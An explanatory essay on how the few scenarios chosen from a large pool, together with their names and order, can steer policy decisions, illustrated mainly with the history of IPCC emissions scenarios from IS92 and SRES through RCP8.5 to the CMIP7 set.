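# How the choice of which scenarios an AI presents can steer policy decisions

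## How a few scenarios are picked from many, and why the pick matters

A scenario is a consistent description of one way the future could go, without any claim that it will happen. Governments and companies use scenarios for decisions whose results depend on things they can't control or predict, such as oil prices or the sea level in 2080. The word became a technical term in the late 1950s. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute that worked on military strategy, applied it to the states of the world in which a weapons system would have to perform, according to the European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009).

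Computers now produce scenarios in bulk. In *Impact of Scenario Selection on Robustness*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2020) reviewed studies of water planning. Studies built on coherent stories about the future usually had three to nine scenarios, while those that let a computer vary the conditions had about 100 to 15,000. Ministers don't have time to read thousands of scenarios, so someone has to narrow them down first.

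The pool is all the scenarios that anyone generated or collected, and the shown set is the few that reach the decision-maker. The selector is the person, committee or AI system that picks the shown set from the pool. The selection rule is the procedure the selector follows, written or unwritten. Even if every scenario in the shown set is accurate, the set can still push the decision one way. This is true whether the selector is a language model condensing a database or a committee of experts, though most of the evidence so far comes from human selectors.

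### Why scenarios come without odds

Unlike a forecast, a scenario doesn't have to be likely. *Scenario forecasting*, part of OTexts' online forecasting textbook, explains that each scenario may have a low probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for 195 member governments, defines scenarios in its glossary as "neither predictions nor forecasts". *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024), a history written mostly by people who had worked on the panel's reports, finds that the panel has treated scenarios this way since it began.

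What good is a description of the future that may well be unlikely? Mainly, it can test a plan. Suppose a coastal defence fails once the sea has risen 30 centimetres. Planners can run the defence through a range of scenarios, see how early the sea reaches that mark in each, and work out how much time they would have to build something else. Scenarios can also get people who disagree into the same conversation, since nobody has to accept a rival's view of the future before starting. (The evidence that any of this improves decisions is thin. The European Environment Agency's review covered 52 pieces of research and found only one empirical study that tied the use of scenarios to how well an organisation performed.)

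Some scientists have pressed for scenarios to come with probabilities. The usual objection is that experts either don't know the odds or can't agree on them, because emissions in 2070 depend on technologies that nobody has invented and on policies that the scenarios' readers may themselves adopt. Counting the scenarios in a pool doesn't give the odds either if one research team submitted two hundred and another submitted three. For this reason, Nappo (2026) argues in *Design principles for the IPCC emission scenario ensemble* that the average scenario in the panel's latest pool has no probabilistic meaning.

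These are decent reasons, but a reader who isn't given odds still has to weigh the scenarios, and the easiest way is probably to weight them equally. If so, whoever chooses the scenarios also determines how much weight each one gets.

### From the question to the briefing

The IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions is a useful example because the panel published both its pool of scenarios and an account of how it chose from them. Most of the scenarios came from integrated assessment models, which are computer models that link the economy, energy, land use and climate.

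The pool of scenarios for the report came from a call that was open for 22 months. It totals 3,131, including national and sectoral scenarios, according to IIASA (2022), the research institute that hosts the resulting database. The panel used to commission scenarios itself, but stopped after an objection at a 2005 workshop that creating scenarios and then assessing them was a conflict of interest. Modelling teams now decide what to submit, and a scenario that never enters the pool cannot be picked for the briefing later. *Past peak prominence* (Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam, 2024) found that a small number of men working in Western Europe and the United States dominate this kind of modelling. Teams with other kinds of model may also submit scenarios, but Nappo notes that filling in all the detail the database requires is a heavy burden for them.

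Next, scenarios that failed basic checks were discarded. Kikstra (2022) counts 2,266 submitted scenarios with global data. About three quarters passed a comparison with the historical record on emissions and energy, and 1,202 also met some further criteria. Few people will object to dropping a model run that gets the recent past wrong, but plausibility is a looser test when the subject is the future. In the most common way of writing scenarios by hand, according to the European Environment Agency, a group chooses the two driving forces it considers most important and uncertain and crosses them like the axes of a graph. Critics say this method tends to throw out surprising developments as "inconsistent". Models may not do better. In a comparison of 22 scenario studies that the agency cites, none of the model-based exercises contained a surprise.

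The climate report then ran each scenario's emissions through simplified climate models and grouped the scenarios by how much warming they produced. This is the natural choice for a climate report, but it emphasizes differences in warming over other differences. Two scenarios in the same group can differ enormously in how much farmland they convert to fuel crops, so a ministry of agriculture might have grouped them differently.

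Picking the scenarios left the most room for judgment. The IPCC narrowed the field with a stricter check against the historical record, then chose five "illustrative mitigation pathways" and two reference pathways with weaker climate policy. The criteria were mostly qualitative, such as relevance to other chapters and whether a scenario's strategy fitted its underlying story. The IPCC says the choice followed storylines of critical strategies that "emerged from the assessment". Statistical tools for sorting a large pool into a few clusters already existed, but the panel relied on expert judgment. That's defensible, but an outsider can't rerun the selection to check that it yields the same seven scenarios. One of the five, for instance, represents heavy use of renewable energy. It comes from one model and carries that model's assumptions about everything else. The IPCC included a second renewables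 scenario, from a different model and with more warming, only as a sensitivity case.

Last, someone has to name the chosen scenarios and put them in order. A name describes one feature of a scenario that differs from the others in hundreds of ways. The International Energy Agency's yearly outlook also presents only a few scenarios, and Evans (2026), in *IEA*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, explains what the three main ones assume. "Current policies" includes only measures that governments have already passed or put into force. "Stated policies" adds firmly developed plans, and "net-zero emissions by 2050" works backwards from a 1.5°C limit on warming. Evans points out that "current policies" amounts to assuming that governments everywhere abandon the plans they have announced. The name makes the scenario sound like a neutral default, and readers would probably respond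 differently if it were called "abandoned plans". Order can matter too. Presenters often show a best, a middle and a worst case, which invites readers to take the middle one as the expected one, and whoever chose the best and worst cases has also decided where the middle falls.

### Selection, framing, falsehood and advice

Selection is easy to confuse with other kinds of influence, so this example keeps the situation fixed. A city is considering a flood barrier, and an engineer has tested the design against 1,000 possible futures. The barrier holds in 900 of them.

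The engineer gives false content if she reports that the barrier held in a future where the model had water pouring over it. Framing is presenting the same content in different words or against a different reference point, as when she writes "fails in 100 futures out of 1,000" instead of "holds in 900". Selection is choosing which futures to describe, as when she describes four accurately but takes all four from the 900 in which the barrier holds. If she tells the mayor to build the barrier, she is recommending an option, which engineers are allowed to do.

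The mayor is much more likely to notice some of these than others. He can see a recommendation and discount it. He can catch false content by checking the report against the model's output. He can correct for framing with the information he already has, because 900 successes out of 1,000 imply 100 failures. Selection is harder to notice, because he could check each of the four futures, find no fault in any of them, and still know nothing about the other 996. To correct for it, he needs the full pool, or at least the selection rule, and he has to think to ask. Psychologists call the failure to allow for missing cases "selection neglect".

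Framing and selection often happen together. For example, when analysts choose a baseline, the scenario against which they measure a policy's effects, they select one scenario from many and then describe every result relative to it.

### Steering that nobody intended

The engineer might be using her four futures to steer the decision on purpose. But the set of scenarios shown, or a headline number drawn from a pool, can also be slanted unintentionally.

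The best-measured case comes from the same IPCC database. In *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, Sognnaes and Peters (2025) recalculated the panel's headline figures, leaving out one model or one study at a time. According to a summary from their institute, CICERO, titled *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, teams submitted results from more than 50 models, but four of them produced two thirds of the emissions scenarios. REMIND alone supplied 42% of the scenarios that limit warming to 1.5°C, and its scenarios cut emissions more slowly in the near term than those from other models. The median scenario cuts greenhouse gases by 43% between 2019 and 2030 with REMIND included, and by 50% without it. Governments wrote the 43% figure into the plan they agreed at the 2022 climate talks in Sharm el-Sheikh.

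Submission was voluntary and one model had more entries than the rest, so this doesn't look like deliberate bias. Leaving REMIND out also reduces the median fall in coal use by 2050 from 95% to 83%, so the effect doesn't run in one political direction. If the pool isn't a sample of anything, neither median is an estimate of anything, and the 50% found without REMIND shouldn't be treated as the true number. Sognnaes and Peters found that weighting by model or by study gives no straightforward fix. In 2026 Dekker, Gidden and Rogelj offered a more flexible scheme that weights scenarios by relevance, quality and diversity. It reduces the dominance of the most common models, but somebody still has to choose the weights.

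According to Nappo, the panel stopped deciding which scenarios to commission and set no limit on how many could come from each model, largely to stay neutral on policy. But accepting every submission is also a way of selecting scenarios, and it gave influence to whoever submitted the most.

Intent does not change how much the 43% influences the official who reads it, but it does matter for assigning blame and choosing a remedy. When an AI selects the scenarios, the question of intent may have no clear answer, which is a good reason to examine the selection rule first.

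### Four scenarios from a thousand

A selection rule that sounds balanced can still leave the selector a lot of room to steer. Suppose a model has estimated a policy's net benefit in 1,000 scenarios, and the results spread evenly from 0 to 100. The selector can show only four and promises to take one from each quarter of the range, so that the set "covers the range". Each quarter holds 250 scenarios, so the selector could keep this promise with nearly four billion different sets of four.

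| How the selector picks within each quarter | Net benefits shown | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5 in expectation | 50 | 12.5 |
| Near the top | about 25, 50, 75 and 100 | about 62.5 | about 25 |
| Near the bottom | about 0, 25, 50 and 75 | about 37.5 | about 0 |

An official who approves the policy only if the average is above 55 would reject it if she saw the whole pool, which averages 50. After the high pick, she approves it. The low pick doesn't change her decision, but it makes a fairly close call look easy, and it would reverse the decision of a colleague whose threshold is 45. Every scenario either of them read was true. Chance can sometimes have the same effect, since about one random draw in twelve averages above 55.

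The calculation assumes that the official takes an equally weighted average of the scenarios she is shown and treats it as the average for the whole pool. If she knew that the selector always picked from the top of each quarter, she could subtract 12.5 from her result to get the pool's average.

She might also be more cautious and judge a policy by its worst case. Then the selector only has to control the lowest of the four scenarios. Suppose she insists that the policy deliver at least 10 whatever happens. She approves it after the high pick, where the worst case is about 25, and refuses it after the low pick, where the worst case is roughly 0. After a random draw she refuses two times in five. With full information she would always refuse, because the true worst case in the pool is 0. For this reader a small set can never make a policy look worse than the pool does, because the worst of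 four scenarios can't be worse than the worst of the thousand they came from.

Both officials judge one policy against a fixed threshold. Officials often compare several policies instead, and then the choice of scenarios may matter less, because a favorable set can raise every policy's score by a similar amount. McPhail and colleagues tested this on a standard textbook problem about an imaginary town that pollutes a lake. They scored 4,611 pollution plans against 300 sets of scenarios, spread over the possible futures in three different ways, and combined the scores using eleven methods, including the average and the worst case. Changing the spread typically moved a plan's score by more than 10% but mostly left the ranking of the plans unchanged.

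That is evidence against the strongest version of the worry, but it comes from one case study, and McPhail and colleagues expect the results to be specific to that lake. Their smallest set had 20 scenarios, several times what fits in a briefing, and nobody chose the sets to favor a particular plan. Rankings have changed in other studies. *Can Exploratory Modeling of Water Scarcity Vulnerabilities and Robustness Be Scenario Neutral?* (2020) compared several ways of sampling water futures and found that the ranking of water users by robustness differed between them. *Evaluating the sensitivity of robust water resource interventions to climate change scenarios*, on a reservoir in Tanzania's Rufiji basin, found that the best designs differed in important ways between groups of climate scenarios.

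McPhail and colleagues describe an airport-planning experiment that suggests the ranking of plans can flip when the range of scenarios widens. It compared a fixed plan with one that adapts as demand changes. The fixed plan did better over a narrow range of future demand, and the adaptive plan did better over a wide one. Someone selecting scenarios who favoured the fixed plan would only have to leave out the extremes to make it look better, and could call them implausible.

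## The climate panel's 40 scenarios of 2000 and the refusal to rank them

The IPCC had trouble choosing scenarios long before its 2022 report. Yohe and Oppenheimer (2011) date the panel's founding to 1988. The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set it up, and it advises the governments that negotiate under the 1992 climate treaty.

Climate modellers need figures for future emissions to project warming, so the panel wrote scenarios to supply them. The first set, SA90, had four scenarios and went into the panel's 1990 report, but hardly anyone used it. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program's *Global-Change Scenarios* (2007), a federal review of scenario exercises, this was because there was little time and almost all the climate simulations then available just doubled the carbon dioxide in the air. Those simulations didn't need a year-by-year path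 of emissions.

### How six scenarios became one

The second set came out in 1992. Its six scenarios, IS92a to IS92f, covered the full range of greenhouse gases and assumed no new climate policy. According to the IPCC, their yearly carbon dioxide emissions from energy and industry in 2100 ranged from 4.6 billion tonnes of carbon, a third below the 1990 level, to 35.8 billion, about six times the 1990 level.

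With a range this wide, whoever picks the baseline has a lot of power over how effective a policy looks. Suppose a treaty would hold emissions in 2100 to 10 billion tonnes. The treaty cuts emissions by 72% compared with the highest scenario, but achieves nothing compared with the lowest, because emissions would have fallen further without it.

In 1994 an IPCC review advised analysts to run their climate models with the full range of the six IS92 scenarios. Many used IS92a alone and called it "business as usual". IS92a was near the middle of the range for world population, economic growth and carbon dioxide, which probably explains its appeal. But the review found that it wasn't central in other ways, particularly in some of its regional assumptions, and that there was no objective basis for calling any of the six the most likely.

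The first full US national assessment of climate impacts, which began in 1997, had little choice of emissions scenario because it needed finished climate simulations by mid-1998. Only two modelling centres had runs that met most of its criteria, and the available runs from both used the IS92a emissions scenario. The two models projected 4.2°C and 2.6°C of global warming by 2100, so the assessment's main scenarios conveyed some uncertainty, but none of it came from emissions.

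In 2000 the IPCC warned that the spread of scenarios in published research might partly reflect how often researchers had used IS92a as a reference. If so, anyone who later compared IS92a with the literature would have found it typical partly because other researchers had copied it.

### Two axes and four storylines

Critics complained that all six of the 1992 scenarios came from a single model and that none showed poor countries coming close to catching up with rich ones. Income per person in developing countries was 6% of the level in industrial countries at the time, and in the scenarios it reached only 17% to 26% after a century.

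In 1996 the panel asked for a new set of scenarios, which became the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios*, or SRES, of 2000. The writing team grew to more than 50 people from 18 countries, according to the IPCC, and included members of six modelling groups. Their instructions barred them from assuming any new climate policy. The team also left out "surprise" and "disaster" scenarios, as the IPCC acknowledged in the report's summary.

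At a workshop in April 1997 the team chose two uncertainties and crossed them. One was whether people would mainly value economic prosperity (A) or balance it with ecological concerns (B). The other was whether the world would keep integrating (1) or break up into regions (2). This gave four storylines, which are short written accounts of how the century might go. In A1, for example, every developing country grows the way Japan and Korea did from the 1950s to the 1980s. The modellers then attached numbers, and the initial targets for 2100 looked like this:

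| Storyline | World | Population | World economy | Model used for the marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Economic, global | 7.1 billion | $530 trillion | AIM (Japan) |
| A2 | Economic, regional | 15.1 billion | $250 trillion | ASF (United States) |
| B1 | Ecological, global | 7.1 billion | $340 trillion | IMAGE (Netherlands) |
| B2 | Ecological, regional | 10.4 billion | $235 trillion | MESSAGE (Austria) |

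The team kept these early numbers even after the United Nations substantially lowered its fertility projections in 1998, while the work was under way.

### The markers came first

The final SRES report had 40 scenarios, including four "markers" that each represented one of the four storylines. The team picked the markers first and produced most of the others afterwards. Climate modellers needed emissions figures for the panel's 2001 report and couldn't wait for SRES, which governments approved only in March 2000. So in April 1998 the team chose one model's version of each storyline as its marker and released the drafts.

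The team then asked the other modelling groups to reproduce the markers' population, economic output and energy use, usually to within 5% or 10%. Of the 40 published scenarios, 26 follow shared worldwide paths for population and output. The IPCC's *Scenarios* chapter in SRES acknowledges that these 26 aren't independent of one another. So when several scenarios in a family resemble the marker, that is poor evidence that the marker is typical, because the team had asked the groups to match it.

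The same chapter lists what the team considered in choosing the markers:

- how well an early version fitted its story
- the preferences of some modelling teams and the features of particular models
- the range of emissions across all four markers
- the use of a different model for each marker

Only the first is clearly about whether a marker represents its own storyline. If one model had produced the best version of two storylines, the wish for four different models would have counted against choosing both versions as markers. The IPCC described the markers as "first among equals" and didn't claim that they were averages.

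The choice of marker mattered most for A1. Its marker, A1B, balances fossil and other energy sources. Other versions of A1 keep roughly the same population and economy but rely on coal, on oil and gas, or on non-fossil technology. Changing the energy mix alone shifts emissions about as much as switching storylines does.

Climate modellers asked in June 1998 for a central case, a high case and a case in which greenhouse gas levels stabilise. The team discussed offering A1B or B2 as the central case, but decided to supply the four marker scenarios, call none of them central and recommend using all four. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many developers use an even number of scenarios to avoid a middle one that users might take as the expected one.

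Governments also influenced which scenarios were shown. At the approval meeting in Kathmandu, the Saudi delegation asked the panel to reduce the two fossil-heavy variants of A1 to one. The panel agreed and based the single variant, A1FI, on the oil-and-gas version. The summary for policymakers presented six illustrative scenarios: the four markers, A1FI and the largely non-fossil A1T. The coal scenarios stayed in the full set of 40, where busy officials were unlikely to see them.

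Researchers then narrowed the set again. Most early climate modelling used A2 and B2, sometimes with A1B, and later work favoured A2 and B1. That was better than relying on IS92a alone, but it wasn't what the panel had recommended.

### Should the scenarios have carried odds?

SRES stated that there was "no single most likely, 'central', or 'best-guess' scenario" and gave no probabilities. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at Stanford University, objected in the journal *Nature* in 2001. The IPCC (2007) later summarized his side's argument that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers will do it themselves, without the established techniques for controlling bias. Critics also argued that the SRES team must have judged what was likely when it chose which scenarios to develop, and that it was withholding those judgments from readers.

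Schneider (2003) later gave an example of what was at stake in *The Case for Climate Change Action*, his testimony to a US Senate committee. He took 3.5°C of warming as a threshold for danger and compared A1FI with A1T. He ran each with a low, a middle and a high estimate of how strongly the climate responds to a doubling of carbon dioxide, using the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of a published distribution. Warming passes the threshold before 2100 with both the middle and high estimates under A1FI, but only with the high estimate under A1T.

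The chance of crossing is therefore at least 50% under A1FI and between 10% and 50% under A1T. Showing an official only one of these two scenarios largely determines whether danger looks more likely than not. Schneider wanted researchers to put probabilities on emissions as well, so that they could combine the two sets of probabilities. He conceded that the answers would stay controversial and dependent on assumptions for a long time.

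Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had both worked on SRES, defended it in *Nature* the same year. Emissions depend on population, economic growth, technology and many other factors, which also depend on one another. According to the U.S. Climate Change Science Program, they replied that assigning odds to a scenario would require odds for the combinations of all these factors. The number of combinations would be very large, they argued, and the resulting probabilities would be spurious.

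Lempert, Nakicenovic and two colleagues (2004) develop the case further in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*. They apply the term "deep uncertainty" to situations in which decision-makers don't know, or can't agree on, how the system works, how likely its inputs are, or how to value the results. They worry that people will treat any published probability distribution as a fact about the world, and that officials will most readily believe the odds that suit their existing priorities.

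Their alternative starts from the policy. An analyst who has run a model thousands of times with randomly chosen inputs would usually report how likely each level of warming is. Lempert and colleagues would instead sort the runs by whether a proposed policy works well or badly, and find out what the bad runs have in common. The analyst can then look for cheap ways to guard against those conditions, and work out how likely they would have to be before a different policy became the better choice. Officials who disagree about the odds may still agree that the odds are below that threshold.

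This is a good answer to the demand for a full set of probabilities, but somebody still chooses the models, the range of inputs and the policies to compare, as Lempert and colleagues acknowledge. They advise critics to ask which plausible options the analyst has neglected.

### What users did without odds

Schneider's prediction came true. According to *Global-Change Scenarios*, many later users assumed the probabilities they needed, for example by counting scenarios or treating every emissions level in the range as equally likely.

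Estimating probabilities by counting scenarios gives inconsistent results. The A1 family has 17 of the 40 scenarios, so a user who counts them all gives an A1 world a probability of about 43%. She gets 50% if she counts the six illustrative scenarios, three of which belong to A1, and 25% if she counts the four storylines. A1 has so many scenarios because the modellers used it to explore different energy technologies, not because they thought it was more likely. They did less of this exploration in the other families to keep the total down.

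But users' bad guesses don't prove that the experts would have guessed well. The reply from Grübler and Nakicenovic is harder to test, since SRES never issued official odds that anyone could misread, though it has some support. Researchers routinely make probabilistic projections of population and economic growth, but they do this much less well for technological innovation, and the A1 variants show how much of the uncertainty about emissions comes from technology.

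Their reply is weak because it fits the storylines better than it fits what people used. An "A1 world" has no clear boundary, so it is hard to say what its probability would mean, but whether emissions in 2100 will exceed the 30 billion tonnes of A2 is a well-defined question. SRES began as a set of complex stories, but most users took only its emissions figures, sometimes with population and economic output, so it ended up closer to a projection of a few quantities. *Global-Change Scenarios* makes roughly the same distinction, arguing that the case for assigning probabilities is strongest for scenarios that mainly project one or a few quantities and weakest for complex stories.

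The SRES organisers also called the illustrative scenarios "equally sound", but insisted this did not mean equally likely. They never explained what the phrase meant. An official might have found even a rough ranking in words more useful.

*Conditional probabilistic estimates of 21st century greenhouse gas emissions* (van Vuuren, de Vries and colleagues, 2008) offers a compromise by estimating probabilities for emissions within each SRES storyline, but not for the storylines themselves. A planner can use these estimates to see how much emissions might vary in an A1 world, but not to decide how much weight to give A1. The argument still isn't settled. *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a book on the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, describes how it resumed over RCP8.5, a later high-emissions pathway.

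### How different were the storylines?

Assigning probabilities to scenarios doesn't help officials consider a future that the set leaves out. All 40 SRES scenarios assumed that poor countries would catch up with rich ones to some degree, partly in response to the complaint about the IPCC's 1992 set, in which the gap never came close to closing. An official who relied on SRES wouldn't see a century in which some poor regions failed to develop, even though climate damage could be hardest to cope with in that kind of future.

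In *Systematic exploration of scenario spaces*, Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues (2016) checked the diversity of the storylines mathematically. They described each future by a list of variables, each with several possible states, and searched for the set of feasible futures that differed most from one another. They found that the four SRES storylines were not maximally diverse.

A much simpler version of their analysis shows how that can happen. In it, three variables with two states each describe every storyline, and the difference between two storylines is the number of variables on which they differ.

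| Storyline | Values | Integration | Do poor countries catch up? (SRES) | Do they catch up? (a more diverse set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Economic | Global | Yes | Yes |
| A2 | Economic | Regional | Yes, slowly | No |
| B1 | Ecological | Global | Yes | No |
| B2 | Ecological | Regional | Yes | Yes |

Four storylines make six pairs. Counting the variables on which each pair differs gives a total of 8 for the SRES set, where some pairs, such as A1 and A2, differ on only one. In the more diverse set every pair differs on two, for a total of 12, the most that four storylines can reach here. This set includes two futures that SRES lacked. One, easy to imagine, is a world of rival regions that leaves the poor behind. The other is a green, globalised world that also leaves the poor behind, and a selector might reject it as infeasible.

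The score also depends on which variables are on the list. Without the third variable, the original four storylines would be as diverse as any four could be. Adding scenarios isn't a complete solution either. In *Diversity in global environmental scenario sets*, Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues (2024) found that six global sets did relatively well on diversity, but that there was a trade-off between covering the possible futures and avoiding scenarios that largely repeat one another.

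## The highest emissions pathway, from outer bound to "business as usual" to withdrawal in 2026

The argument over how likely each scenario was resumed with the four that succeeded SRES in 2011. Researchers misread one of them, RCP8.5, as "business as usual", much as they had misread IS92a. RCP8.5 was at the top of its range, while IS92a had at least been near the middle.

### Four pathways spaced for climate models

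Radiative forcing is the change in the balance between the energy the Earth receives and the energy it sends back to space, measured in watts per square metre. Greenhouse gases make it positive, and the planet then warms until the two flows match again.

The 2011 scenarios are called representative concentration pathways, or RCPs. Each has a number (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 or 8.5) that gives its forcing in 2100. The four represent a much larger set of scenarios in the scientific literature, according to *Factcheck*, a Carbon Brief article by McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026). The SRES team had started with stories and derived emissions from them, but the RCPs started with forcing, since many different populations and economies could produce the same forcing.

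Only RCP8.5 assumed no climate policy at all. *On the death of RCP8.5*, by Hausfather, Peters and Forster, places its emissions at around the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available. About one in ten of those scenarios had higher emissions, and some had emissions as low as those of RCP4.5.

Such a high pathway is useful in a set of four because it gives a strong signal and lets researchers study things that may happen only in a much hotter world, such as the collapse of an ice sheet or the failure of known ways of adapting. A strong signal matters because climate models take so much computing time that modelling centres can run only a few scenarios, and the climate's natural variation from decade to decade can make the results of two close pathways impossible to tell apart. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and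 colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier proposal that pathways should differ by 0.25 to 0.3°C of global warming.

None of this requires the pathway to be likely. An engineer who loads a test beam until it breaks isn't forecasting the traffic.

### How the top pathway became the expected one

Hausfather and colleagues attribute the misreading partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who develop the scenarios and the climate scientists who use them. The make-up of the set probably contributed too, because only one of the four pathways gave researchers a world without climate policy to compare with a world that had it. The literature included no-policy scenarios with lower emissions, but climate modellers didn't run them. As a result of this large-scale selection neglect, one scenario from near the top of the pool came to represent the whole pool.

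Emissions trends also made RCP8.5 look realistic. When it came out, global carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%, according to McSweeney and colleagues. Emissions roughly followed the pathway until the early 2010s. Growth then slowed, and over the past decade emissions have been closer to RCP4.5.

In 2017 modellers introduced the shared socioeconomic pathways (SSPs), five storylines about population, growth and technology. The top scenario, SSP5-8.5, succeeded RCP8.5 and combines the fifth storyline, fossil-fuelled growth, with a forcing of 8.5. The IPCC's 2013 report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by 2081–2100 under RCP8.5, and its next assessment gave 4.4°C under SSP5-8.5.

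Scenario sets are also slow to change. The SSP scenarios used historical data up to 2015, and the climate model runs weren't complete until 2020, so several of the projected years had already passed. Researchers who study floods or harvests can't start until those runs are complete.

Estimates of how often researchers used these pathways are rough. Roger Pielke Jr., a scholar at the American Enterprise Institute and a persistent critic of RCP8.5, refers to "tens of thousands of studies" that rely on it and two related scenarios. *The Retreat Continues* (Pielke, 2026) gives no method for that figure and doesn't separate the studies that used the pathway as an upper bound from those that mistakenly treated it as the expected future.

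Outside research, the best-documented users of RCP8.5 are US federal agencies, though the two accounts given here come from opponents of the practice. A White House executive order of May 2025 states that agencies had used RCP8.5 to assess the effects of climate change in a "higher" warming scenario. Two years earlier, Project 2025, a policy plan from the conservative Heritage Foundation, urged the next government to stop the Environmental Protection Agency from using "unrealistic climate scenarios", including ones based on RCP8.5, as inputs to regulation.

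Financial stress tests also use RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5. In *CMIP7 and the future of climate scenarios*, written for JBA Risk Management, a firm that models natural hazards, Young considers whether readers should abandon severe tests based on these pathways. Young argues that less plausible emissions don't automatically mean less severe physical risk.

A bank testing whether it could survive a very bad outcome has good reason to pick an extreme scenario. But a regulator weighing the cost of a rule against the damage it prevents needs an estimate of expected damage, and a scenario from the top of the range will inflate that estimate unless lower scenarios balance it.

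### Coal and the case for keeping a high pathway

In RCP8.5, global coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. Late in the century, after oil reserves run out, the world turns coal into vehicle fuel. In 2017, Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi questioned whether the world had enough recoverable coal for this, and called such a return to coal "exceptionally unlikely".

Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters took the criticism to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2020. They asked people to stop presenting the worst case as the most likely outcome, and argued that RCP8.5 was becoming less plausible every year as clean energy got cheaper and coal use levelled off. They didn't think this made cutting emissions less urgent.

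Pielke and Ritchie went further in 2021, arguing that climate research and the IPCC's assessments had misused scenarios for more than a decade, partly by treating an extreme case as the likely future without policy. They also objected to comparisons between pathways that differ in much more than policy. This objection gets less attention but may matter more for officials. Different teams produced RCP8.5 and RCP4.5 with different models, so the gap between them reflects differences in population, growth and technology as well as climate policy. Treating the whole gap as the benefit of policy credits policy with the effects of those other differences.

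Some replies conceded the point about the label. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, a post on the climate scientists' blog RealClimate, was happy to drop the term "business as usual" but didn't think the change was very substantive. Other scientists argued that RCP8.5 still matched total historical carbon dioxide emissions, or that researchers need high-emissions scenarios to find risks that appear only at high warming.

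Another defence of RCP8.5 is that warming can release carbon dioxide and methane from natural stores such as thawing soil. Because of this feedback, human emissions well below those of RCP8.5 could still produce more forcing than modellers first assumed. This is a good reason to run climate models at high forcing, but it does not support the pathway's coal assumptions. The source of the extra carbon hardly matters for a study of sea walls, but it matters a great deal to an official deciding what to do about power stations.

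### Seven new scenarios

Climate modelling centres run their experiments in rounds under the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP). The seventh round will supply results for the IPCC's next assessment, and a group called ScenarioMIP designs the scenarios for that round. Van Vuuren and colleagues write in the group's design paper, published in April 2026, that the high emissions of SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the emergence of climate policy and the recent trend in emissions.

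The April paper showed placeholder figures. The final versions from the models appeared in an archive by mid-July, and ScenarioMIP lifted its restrictions on discussing the full data on 1 September. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the final versions through a simple climate model and got the central estimates below.

| Scenario | What happens | Model | Net CO2, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100 |
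|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | GCAM | 3,820 | 3.3°C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | IMAGE | 2,814 | 2.9°C |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | WITCH | 2,566 | 2.8°C |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero CO2 by 2100 | COFFEE | 1,757 | 2.3°C |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 673 | 1.8°C |
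| Low-to-Negative | A larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then large removals | AIM | 384 | 1.7°C |
| Very Low | As small an overshoot of 1.5°C as is plausible | REMIND-MAgPIE | 310 | 1.6°C |

The top of the range had hardly moved in three generations. In the same simple model, A1FI from SRES reaches 4.6°C in 2100, RCP8.5 reaches 4.9°C and SSP5-8.5 about 4.6°C. The new High scenario is more than a degree cooler and has half the carbon dioxide of SSP5-8.5. (The bottom of the range moved up slightly, because emissions didn't fall after 2020 as the old low scenarios had assumed.)

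The final versions also have lower fossil fuel emissions than the April placeholders. Pielke calculates that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels up to 2100 fell by about a fifth in both scenarios, from 4,349 to 3,438 billion tonnes in High and from 3,098 to 2,528 in Medium. But the central estimates of warming barely changed, staying at about 3.3°C in High and rising from 2.8°C to 2.9°C in Medium. Changes in other gases and in land use may have offset the drop in fossil emissions. Someone can therefore make the revision look large or small by choosing whether to quote the fossil emissions or the warming.

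To avoid another "business as usual" misreading, Van Vuuren and colleagues state that High is neither business as usual nor a no-policy reference for the other scenarios, and that readers should not take Medium as the most likely outcome. The set no longer includes a no-policy scenario. This removes the scenario that people misread, but leaves analysts without a ready baseline for measuring everything climate policy has achieved so far.

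Van Vuuren and colleagues also decline to give probabilities, because the methods for estimating them rest on judgments that researchers don't widely share. But they define a plausible scenario as one with a non-negligible likelihood, so calling an emissions level implausible implies that its likelihood is negligible. They also say that High and Very Low are probably less likely than the scenarios between them, because both are meant to push the limits of plausibility. This is more information about likelihood than SRES offered. They call plausibility a subjective judgment, and theirs comes with a large caveat because all seven scenarios leave out the damage that climate change would do to economies and farming.

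The name "Medium" may also mislead readers, because that scenario is the second-highest of the seven in both total carbon dioxide and warming. Three of the seven explore the goals of the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, and they lower the set's average warming. A reader who naively weighted all seven equally would expect 2.3°C of warming, 0.6°C less than under Medium, the scenario for current policies.

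Lowering the highest pathway also has a drawback for climate modellers. Warming in 2100 varied by 3.2°C across the old SSP scenarios, but varies by only 1.7°C across the new ones. Five of the seven new scenarios end the century within 0.1°C of a neighbour, much closer than earlier work recommended. They still reach those temperatures in different ways, so comparing them can show, for instance, whether the climate recovers after temperatures overshoot and fall back. Van Vuuren and colleagues also encourage other researchers to produce idealised scenarios above or below the set. Modellers could then still use a very high pathway to study physics without presenting it to officials as a plausible future.

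### Is SSP3-7.0 implausible too?

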